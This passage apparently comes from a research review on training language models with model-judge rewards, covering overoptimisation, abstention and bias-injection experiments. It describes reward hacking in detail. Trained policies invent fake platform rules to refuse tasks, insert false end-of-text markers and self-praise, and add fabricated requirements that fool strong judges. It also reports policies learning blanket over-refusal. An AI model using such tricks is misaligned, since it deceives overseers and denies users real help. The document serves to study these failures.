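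A judge without a reference accepts many ordinary mistakes from the start, and a weak policy makes them often. In the pair with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the policy wrote 64 answers per step, about 76% of them wrong, and the judge's initial false-positive rate was about 27%. If we treat all wrong answers as one pattern, the exposure is 64 × 0.76 × 0.27 ≈ 13 rewarded mistakes per step, about a fifth of the policy's answers. In the worked example with an exposure of 2.0, that share is less than 1%.

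A judge that reads the reference answer blocks this route. It still has odd flaws, such as accepting a brace as an answer, but a policy that has learned to write normal solutions rarely produces the outputs that trigger them. If the policy does find such an output, it can do great damage because the same string works on every problem.

The comparison is inexact because the two experiments used different policies, prompts and problems. Lyu's team also counted only their 14 patterns as exploitation, so they would have missed a gradual rise in persuasive wrong solutions. Still, the results suggest that developers should check for odd strings when the judge has a reference, since a search can find these in advance, and for the policy's everyday errors when it doesn't, since the judge rewards those from the first step.

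### What a policy carries over to new questions

When a judge wrongly accepts an answer in training, the policy may learn only that one mistake or something it will apply elsewhere. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) investigated this with 814 training runs on two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The policies answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run trained on 750 questions and tested the policy on about as many new ones. The graders included the answer key, five reference-free judges of roughly the policies' size, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model.

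#### Verdicts on single answers

One artificial grader rewarded a random 35% of all possible wrong answers, so there was no pattern to learn. The policies memorised individual rewarded mistakes instead. After training, 83–85% of their wrong answers on the training questions earned a reward, compared with 35–36% on new questions, which is chance level.

Correct verdicts carried over to new questions hardly any better. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained policy. The rule draws 32 answers per question and says "I don't know" as often as the trained policy does, choosing the questions where the 32 answers agree least. On a scale where 100 means every answer is right, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Policies trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with a judge that could read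 the reference scored 1.0 above it. The graders' knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

The training was still useful, because the trained policies could do with one answer what the untrained ones needed 32 samples to do. They had learned to act on their own uncertainty, but had learned few new facts.

#### Verdicts on kinds of question

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Rome" in all 32 samples when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire. After training with a strict judge, it answered "I don't know". It did the same for 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had given correctly before training, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but it still answered for Kazakhstan. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", the model again gave about 94% of the lost capitals.

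The Qwen judge also recognized these capitals, but the team had raised its threshold for accepting an answer. At the usual threshold, it accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, including too many wrong ones to teach a policy to abstain. At the strictest setting, it accepted an answer only if it assigned a probability of about 98% to the answer being correct. It assigned 96% to Rome being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer.

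There were only twelve capitals of former states in the training set that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven. To find out whether those few verdicts had caused the whole loss, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the twelve. This time they used a milder threshold, at which the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key:

| | Twelve answers accepted | Twelve answers rejected |
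|---|---|---|
| Unseen capitals of former states refused | 5% | 90% |
| Unseen capitals of present-day states refused | 0% | 2% |
| All new questions refused | 8% | 6% |
| Score by the answer key | 74.1 | 71.4 |

Twelve of the 750 verdicts raised the refusal rate in the category from 5% (0% to 13% across three runs) to 90% (79% to 100% across three runs). A developer who tracked only the overall refusal rate would have missed this, because the policy that refused most questions in the category refused slightly fewer questions in total.

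The policy was also stricter than its judge. With the strict judges, Llama refused most of the former-capital questions on which its own judge would have accepted an answer. The policy turned the judge's moderate doubt about this kind of question into a near-rule of refusing it. The same happened with questions about which country a place is in.

#### A vote of five judges

A panel of five judges did not solve the problem, although its AUC for telling right answers from wrong was higher than that of any single member. When the team made the panel as strict as the single judges, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known.

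A majority vote didn't correct the judges' errors because they tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, the question set with the capitals, at least two of the other three judges the team compared usually rejected it too. Afrin and Shihab warn about this kind of shared error. A looser panel rejected only two to four of the twelve, but nobody trained a policy with it.

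#### The role of the KL penalty

In Wang's experiments, policies also fooled their judges on held-out problems, which seems to contradict the finding that accepted mistakes stay on the training questions. A plausible explanation is that a policy can reuse a way of writing wrong solutions on any word problem, whereas a wrong capital only applies to one country. The factual policies also carried over whatever they learned about the *form* of an answer. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

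The studies also differ in their use of a KL penalty: Wang used none, while Yue and Vance used a fairly strong one. In a few runs without the penalty, 22–94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed. In two of those runs, with a lenient judge, the share of questions that Llama could answer correctly fell from 75% to 39%. Two Qwen runs without the penalty did not lose accuracy. The penalty may therefore have protected true utility here, in contrast to what Gao and colleagues found with reward models, but the evidence comes from very few runs.

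### The policy's own vote as the reward

A grader may not need any knowledge if what it knows hardly carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The method uses no labels and no judge, and the votes are fixed before training starts, so they can't change as the policy changes.

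Here are the results on PopQA:

| Reward | Qwen, score | Llama, score | Former capitals refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0%, 2% |
| Own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9%, 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, usual threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, strictest threshold | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82%, 98% |

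Across both policies and three question sets, training on the policy's own vote gave scores that were on average 0.2 points lower than training on the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher).

That average slightly overstates how well the model's own vote did, because the answer-key reward it was compared with was poor on one of the question sets. That reward compared strings and rejected more than a third of the right answers. Four of the six Qwen runs trained with it ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

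Training with the vote failed on TriviaQA with the Qwen policy, scoring 3.4 points below training with the answer key. This policy was overconfident. On TriviaQA, its answers were right at least half the time only once 29 of 32 samples agreed, while on most sets the number needed was well below 20 or just above it. With the threshold at 20, the vote rewarded too many confident mistakes, and the policy learned to answer nearly everything. Raising the threshold to 27 solved the problem.

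The method still needs some labelled questions to find the right threshold. Yue and Vance estimated it from 100 and got rather wide ranges. A vote also can't correct a mistake that the policy makes consistently. In medical advice, 32 replies might agree that the father can rest at home, and the vote would reward all of them. The method suits tasks where the aim is to say "I don't know" at the right time, because the policy's own agreement already indicates that fairly well.

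### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

On checkable tasks, an experimenter can establish that a judge's reward caused a failure by replacing that reward with true labels and changing nothing else. This isn't possible for medical advice. Checkable tasks are also a good place to try out warning signs before relying on them elsewhere.

Some of those signs can be measured without an answer key. A developer can take the replies that an untrained medical assistant gives most consistently, sort them by topic and count how many the judge rejects. If the judge rejects most replies about head injuries, the policy may learn to avoid the topic. On factual questions, this count ranked the kinds of question almost exactly as a count based on labelled answers did. Exposure is harder to measure without an answer key because it requires a false-positive rate, and only doctors can tell which medical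 replies the judge wrongly accepted.

These numbers shouldn't be applied to other tasks. A judge that accepts 27% of wrong arithmetic solutions might accept a far larger share of wrong medical advice, or a smaller one. The judge can check arithmetic by redoing the sum, but many different replies to the woman would be good enough, so it has less need to find the single right one.

These experiments also have no specification error, because the judges were asked whether an answer is correct, which is what the key measures. All the damage came from judge error. Experiments that hide an answer key therefore can't measure how often a rubric for medical advice would leave out a danger such as aspirin.

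Yue and Vance tried to extend their work to open-ended tasks. They collected replies to 1,700 harmless and harmful requests and looked for topics on which judges tended to reject harmless replies. The rejections were spread fairly evenly over the topics, so there was no blind spot for a policy to learn, and they didn't train one. It is still unknown whether a judge's doubts spread through open-ended writing as they did through the capitals.

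## Training with a stronger judge or an added bias as the yardstick

No program can grade a reply to the woman whose father hit his head, so an experimenter who trains a policy to write such replies has no correct answers to check them against. Some experiments therefore use a stronger judge, the *gold-standard judge*, as a stand-in for true utility. The experimenter trains the policy against a weaker judge and checks whether the gold-standard judge's scores also rise. Other experiments add a deliberate bias to an ordinary judge, such as a bonus for self-praise in a reply. The experimenter can then subtract the bonus to recover the judge's original score.

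### A reward model instead of human raters

Gao and colleagues used a gold-standard model in 2022 because human comparisons were too expensive. Tracking quality over a whole training run takes a very large number of ratings, especially when the differences are small. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from earlier work on human preferences, and they treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, the reply with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of them.

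The gold model could score as many replies as they liked, so they could fit curves to the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is:

best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β · log d)

A larger α makes the gain rise faster, and a larger β makes it peak earlier and lower. Both coefficients depend on the reward model. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain is then 0.99 with 16 samples, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. The team settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict the results for 60,000.

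In reinforcement learning, β was smaller for larger reward models, while α hardly changed. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. With β reduced to 0.3, it peaks at 106 nats, with a gain of 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

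A larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was about the same. This fits the evidence from hidden answer keys that a judge's quality matters more than how much stronger it is than the policy, though both findings come from only two policy sizes.

Gao's team pointed out that their design leaves out any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want, which a policy can exploit without lowering its gold score. They also warned that reward models may share errors, in which case results from this artificial setting might not carry over to real ones.

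### Later tests of the curves

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the yardstick. The curve fit the relationship between win rate and the distance the policy had moved with about half the error of a simple quadratic.

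Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√( smaller of log M and K )

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. Extra divergence stops helping once K passes log M, up to a constant factor. The gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which increases the gain by about 12% even with no limit on K. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the experiments.

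Each of these curves plots a model's ratings of the outputs. Their smoothness makes overoptimisation look manageable, since a developer could estimate the peak and stop training there, but the peak only shows where the model's ratings are highest.

### Judges that score without reasoning

Liu and colleagues applied the design to language-model judges in March 2026. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were the Qwen3 models that had learned to reproduce its scores. The team trained three instruction-tuned policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen. They then compared the training judge's scores with the gold-standard judge's on 1,000 further prompts.

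When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy ended in severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. With a larger judge, gold scores fell later and usually peaked higher, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Liu's team tried two remedies with that judge. They added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, and the Llama policy hacked the judge in a similar way each time. They also had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for every prompt, which the judge received both during its own training and while training the policies. The rubrics brought the judge's scores closer to the gold-standard judge's on fixed outputs, but the policies still hacked it.

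### Judges that reason before scoring

The policies' scores from the gold-standard judge kept rising when the training judges were reasoning models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. By the end, both the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored the policies highly on prompts outside the training set.

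A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned therefore seemed to succeed where a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason had failed. Liu and colleagues varied the recipe to find out what mattered:

- When judges learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the policies hacked them.
- An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning suffered worse hacking than one that wrote about 200. The full version wrote about 980 and produced the highest gold scores on average.
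- An ordinary Qwen3-4B, with reasoning but no special training as a judge, improved the policies only a little.
- With the smallest judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, reasoning made the hacking less severe, but gold scores still fell as training went on.

Taken alone, the curves suggest that a judge needs to copy the gold-standard judge's reasoning, at length, before a policy can train against it safely.

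### Outputs that fool the gold-standard judge

After 1,100 training steps with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked. Given a request for an essay about good habits, it refused and claimed that a nonexistent platform rule forbade such essays. It then marked the end of its reply, added a note that the refusal was correct and well explained, and made up the text of a rule banning this request. Liu's team inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

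The gold-standard judge gave the refusal 9 out of 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the made-up policy as real and concluded that refusing was correct. By that standard, a reply telling the woman that medical questions are forbidden might receive full marks.

The judge's prompt marked where the output began and ended, and it included the rule against outputs written to get a high score. The team rewrote the prompt several times, added rules aimed at this specific pattern, and put rules in the system message, which models learn to treat as more authoritative than the rest. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads. The judge still failed to detect the pattern.

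Other judges were vulnerable too. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which a judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and a little below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder questions, which are mostly about software and mathematics. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower than the Llama policy. The team attributes this to differences between the starting models.

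These outputs show that the gold scores reported earlier for the reasoning-judge policies rose because the best of those policies had learned to produce deceptive outputs that the gold judge overrated. The usual warning sign, a gap between the training judge's score and the gold score, never appeared. In terms of the theory of shared errors, the two judges made the same mistake, so their agreement was not evidence of quality.

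The policy learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b without training against it, possibly because the training judge had picked up the larger model's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. Consistent with this, policies trained against judges that had not imitated that reasoning fooled those judges in ways that did not fool gpt-oss-120b. But GPT-4.1 was also deceived, and it had no part in the training, so part of the weakness must be common to several models. A judge can mistake a claim about the rules for an actual rule when the claim appears in the text it is assessing.

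A gold-standard judge is therefore better at revealing failure than at confirming success. If its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, the training judge has probably missed a problem. If both rise, the policy may be improving, or it may be exploiting an error that both judges make. Reading even twenty outputs would have been enough to tell here, because a missing essay is easy to spot. Plausible falsehoods in a complete essay would be harder to catch.

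### Agreement on fixed outputs

Liu and colleagues had also tested the judges before using them in training. They measured agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 examples by *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance (on the scale used here), and which counts large differences between scores more heavily than small ones. The last column gives the gold scores during training:

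| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The policies hacked the judge with the highest agreement. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than one point, but training with one lowered gold scores and training with the other raised them. Gao's team had found weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. That does not seem to hold for judges trained in different ways.

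Judges that reason before answering may not make better rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare creative writing, then used them to train policies with DPO on freshly generated outputs. The yardstick was a 32-billion-parameter judge. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed comparisons, but the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Some reasoning judges were also more useful as rewards partway through their own training than at the end, when they were more accurate.

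This looks like the opposite of what Liu's team found, possibly because the two studies used different kinds of reasoning judge. Raychev's reasoning judges learned through GRPO, and Liu's judges that learned to reason only through GRPO also failed. Raychev's answer-only judges learned by imitating labels, so the effect could come from either the reasoning or the training method. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with another judge as the yardstick and got no clear result. They did find that larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

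### Comparing pairs instead of scoring

Liu's team also trained two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to judge which of two outputs is better. The judge that reasoned agreed with the gold-standard judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the one that didn't reason agreed on 90.0%. Each output's reward was its win rate within its group, and the team tracked progress by comparing the policy's outputs with GPT-4o's.

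The results matched those for scores. The Llama policy hacked the judge that did not reason, but achieved strong gold results when trained with the judge that did. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its harder questions, where o3 scored 86.8%. The benchmark corrects these scores for length and formatting. Without the correction, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, well above every other model in the comparison.

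The policy had again learned to deceive judges. Its outputs contained repeated claims about their own quality and false signs that the text had ended. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that the output met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark the competing answer down for not meeting them. This trick works especially well in comparisons because it makes the competing answer look worse as well as making the policy's look better.

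Pairwise training took about six times as long as training with scores on the same hardware. A run with scores and a reasoning judge took around 120 hours for 1,200 steps, using 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judge. A pairwise run with the same number of steps would take about a month. The team therefore ran no larger pairwise experiments, and these results come from a single policy model.

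### Panels as the yardstick

Using several strong judges can make the yardstick harder to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues used the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on each rubric criterion as their yardstick. They call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth. Its members' verdicts matched those of human graders with an F1 score of 79 to 81 out of 100, which is about as well as human graders agree with each other. F1 combines the share of met criteria that a judge finds with the share of its acceptances that are right.

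A trick now has to fool a panel of three models from different companies. A rubric also asks whether the reply did particular things, such as sending the father to a doctor that day, so a policy gains little by refusing and calling the refusal appropriate. This yardstick exposed the errors of a weak judge. Gupta and Joshi report that during medical training with a weak judge, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria for which the policy newly gained credit, from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger training judge.

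Models from different companies still share many errors, so a panel reduces the risk that one deception will fool every judge but doesn't remove it. Some studies also still use a single judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), published six months after Liu's study, used gpt-oss-120b to grade policies trained on medical and scientific rubrics. One of its training judges was gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family. Two judges this closely related are likely to share some weaknesses, although the deceptive refusals might well have failed under those rubrics.

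### Adding a known bias

Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment in which the experimenter knows one of the judge's errors exactly, because the experimenter put it there. One judge scores each output against the rubric in the usual way, which gives the clean score. A second judge checks the output for a particular feature, and the policy's reward is:

reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

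where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In their division of a judge's score into utility, bias and noise, the bonus is a bias of known size. If the reward rises while the clean score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the bonus.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The team used two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench. They tried four features on each, so there were eight settings:

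- particular words or phrases
- a warm closing, such as a blessing or a reassurance
- praise for the response itself
- a fixed three-part structure

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases. It never learned to add warm closings on VerInstruct or to use the three-part structure on HealthBench. Wang's team suspect that these features are so rare in responses to those prompts that the policy would need many more training steps to find them.

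A few outputs will show any of these features by chance, so the team set thresholds for both the average gap between the reward and the clean score and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature. They counted hacking as having begun when both thresholds were met. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that one output in five earned it. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. For the phrases on HealthBench, all twelve gave a step between 91 and 95. For the three-part structure on VerInstruct, the steps ranged from 301 to 443, so its starting point is much less certain.

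| Prompts | Feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrases | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

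### Why some biases take off sooner

The *odds ratio* in the table shows whether a feature tends to occur in good responses or bad ones. Wang's team computed it from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted a response as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful responses / odds of the feature among the rest

Suppose 40 of 1,000 successful responses contain self-praise, and 70 of 1,000 unsuccessful ones do. The odds of self-praise are 40/960 ≈ 0.042 and 70/930 ≈ 0.075, so the odds ratio is 0.55, which means self-praise is more common in the unsuccessful responses.

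Within each set of prompts, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset. This is probably because ordinary training reinforces whatever good responses contain. If successful medical replies often end with a reassurance, the clean score makes reassurances more common even without the bonus, and the policy soon produces many rewarded examples. Self-praise, by contrast, has to spread through the bonus alone.

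The relation is weaker across the two sets of prompts. Particular words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio of all, but began rising sharply later than two of the HealthBench features. The rank correlation is −0.83, which is suggestive but based on only six runs. The ratio also ignores how common a feature is, so five self-praising responses in a thousand could give the same ratio as a hundred. The team attributes the lack of hacking in two settings to the features being rare.

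After the onset, most features spread quickly, but the three-part structure did not, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. When the team prompted Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time, warm closings in 99% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the structure in only 66%. The team also varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, and larger bonuses made the onset earlier, but features with a lower odds ratio still started spreading later. The structure took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the top-scoring outputs regardless of the bonus size.

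### The loss of true utility

The team trained a control policy on each set of prompts with the clean score alone. On HealthBench, the control's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy trained with a bonus for particular phrases reached 44.4, and the one with a bonus for warm closings reached 43.2, so both improved less than half as much as the control. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1, which is 6.7 points below where it started.

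For VerInstruct, the benchmark was IFBench, which is a better yardstick than another judge because a program can check whether its instructions were followed. The untrained model scored 31.7 and the control 33.3. All three policies that exploited a bonus scored below the untrained model, and the one that praised itself was again the lowest, at 23.7.

The bias that took longest to appear therefore did the most damage on both sets. The odds ratio may explain this too. A feature that occurs mostly in poor responses can pull the policy towards writing poor responses, whereas a warm closing can be added to a good reply with little harm. This is a guess, based on only two self-praise runs, but it suggests that a bias can still do damage later in training even if it has not appeared for a long time.

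Arena-Hard scores reflected only part of this damage. The score fell from 10.3 before training to 7.0 for the policy that learned the three-part structure, and to 8.5 for the one that learned to praise itself on HealthBench. But the policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for its control. Wang and colleagues think the benchmark's judge may share the preferences that the policy learned to satisfy. Liu's team found a much more extreme case of this problem on a later version of the benchmark.

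### How far an added bias resembles a natural one

CHERRL can establish cause, which a gold-standard judge can't. The control differs from the other runs only in the bonus, so the bonus must be responsible for any consistent difference between them. But the clean score comes from an ordinary judge, and "clean" means only that no bonus has been added. If that judge overrates long replies, a policy that pads its answers raises the clean score and the reward equally, and the gap between them stays the same. The gap therefore measures how much the policy exploits the added bonus, but not how much it exploits the judge's existing errors.

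The bonus is also very large. It adds 0.5 to the reward, when a clean score above 0.5 counts as success. Suppose seven replies in a group of eight have a clean score of 0.6, and the eighth has a clean score of 0.3 but praises itself. The eighth gets a reward of 0.8, the highest in the group, so GRPO reinforces the worst reply as strongly as possible. A natural bias might add 0.05, which would change the ranking only among replies of nearly equal quality.

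Natural biases can also be more complicated. In CHERRL, each feature earns its bonus whenever the second judge detects it, whatever the prompt or surrounding content. The refusals that deceived gpt-oss-120b combined several elements, including a made-up policy tailored to the request, and gold scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The model being trained may need to find several such elements together before any of them raises the reward, so the onset times in CHERRL are a poor guide to how long a developer has before a model starts exploiting a natural bias.

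Lyu and colleagues calculated exposure for natural flaws from how often the policy writes a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. CHERRL mainly varies the first, because the judge almost always gives the bonus once the feature is present. This makes the effect of the policy's habits easier to study, but it leaves out the many natural flaws that a judge rewards only some of the time.

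## Human ratings and reports from systems in use

People may recognize poor outputs that both a policy's training judge and a stronger judge overrate. Many studies of judge rewards omit human ratings because collecting them takes time and money, but several that include them report clear improvements.

### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two sources of feedback directly. They took pairs of outputs that people had already compared and asked PaLM 2 L, a large Google model of the time, to choose between them again. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI choices, then used each to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. Human raters ranked the results:

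| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scores preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, AI feedback did better than human feedback. Raters considered 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI feedback harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Both kinds of training made outputs longer, which may have swayed the raters, but both policies still beat the starting model after the team corrected for length. On a further dataset, neither policy clearly improved after that correction.

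The AI labels for summaries matched 78% of the human choices. People agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset, but Lee's team tested the AI only on pairs where the human raters were confident, which made its test easier.

A much weaker judge, PaLM 2 XS, worked almost as well. Its labels matched only 63% of the human choices, yet raters preferred the policy trained on them to the starting model 68% of the time. Many of its errors may have been noise, which a reward model can average out over thousands of pairs.

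For the last row of the table, the team skipped the reward model and used PaLM 2 XS's expected score, on a scale of 1 to 10, as the reward. In helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the starting policy, so the policy improved without a stronger model. The judge was frozen, so its scoring couldn't become more lenient during training, as the scoring of Dash's judge did.

### Research plans rated by experts

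The real test of a research plan is to carry it out, but that is far too slow for training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics instead. Other models read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, was given only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model judged the policy's plans using both the goal and the criteria. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as vagueness and unnecessary cost. Plans longer than 750 words incurred a penalty.

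The team then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with the original model's on 100 goals. Three experts assessed each goal, with 45 minutes for each assessment.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better at meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
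| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's plan twice. The average score rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

The weak result on feasibility is consistent with a flaw in the training judge. That judge rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger judge used to monitor the run, rated them as less efficient. The experts' ratings fit Claude's assessment. The stronger judge's ratings were a useful warning in this case, although a panel of three frontier models agreed only weakly with the experts on individual plans (kappa 0.30).

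The experts also saw only one version of the policy, from step 100. Goel's team chose it because the training judge's scores kept rising while Claude's began to diverge from them at about step 120. Their result shows that judge-based training can help when somebody stops it in time. The experts might have judged a later version differently, since the team found that later plans contained more superfluous detail.

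### Consultations rated by clinicians

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain, this one in medicine. They trained Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, to conduct consultations of up to 60 messages with a patient played by another model. In one case, a woman has swollen lips and suspects an allergy. She takes "a blood pressure pill" but gives its name only if the doctor asks. Some blood pressure drugs cause this kind of swelling, so a doctor who accepts her explanation may miss the cause.

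A judge scored each consultation for diagnosis, management, communication and other qualities, and deducted points for unsafe behaviour. Its rubric was based on the written facts of the case, including those the patient held back.

Clinicians compared consultations from 97 simulated cases without knowing which model had conducted them. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases (95% interval roughly 81% to 94%), its information gathering in 90.7% and its management plan in 75.3%. In separate tests with difficult patients, the trained model missed about a third fewer warning signs.

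This is strong evidence that a judge's reward can improve performance on an important task, at least in simulation. The clinicians compared the trained model with the model it started from, so their ratings don't show how it compares with a doctor. Real patients may also behave in ways the simulator doesn't, and Liévin's team say the model still needs testing in real clinical work.

Goel's and Liévin's judges both had information that the policy lacked. Goel's judge had criteria taken from a finished paper, and Liévin's had the facts of the case. In Liu's experiments, a model wrote a rubric for each prompt, which gave the judge much less new information, and these rubrics failed to prevent hacking. The difference in information may partly explain why Goel and Liévin got better results, although the studies differ in many other ways.

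### Gains that only models have measured

Model and human ratings can both show that a policy improved but differ on how much. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, collected human ratings of replies in 47 language varieties and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on them. They used the judge to train a policy of the same size to write more like a native speaker. Both model and human ratings showed an improvement, but the gain estimated by the models was 0.6 higher, a substantial difference given that ratings in the dataset run from 1 to 5.

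Many published gains are not backed by human ratings. Goel and colleagues could afford experts only for machine learning, so they relied on three frontier models to assess their plans for medicine and other sciences. Gunjal and colleagues measured their policies with a rubric judge and multiple-choice questions. They also tested rubrics against known preferences by asking judges to score preferred and rejected replies, but this tested the judges rather than the trained policies. If the overestimate in *MENLO* is typical, such studies may be right that training helped but overstate how much.

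### Answers that persuade people

Human approval is also a stand-in reward. Suppose the woman receives two replies, one telling her to take her father to a doctor and the other reassuring her that he can rest at home. She may well prefer the second, and if she rates it straight away, no sign of a bleed will have appeared yet.

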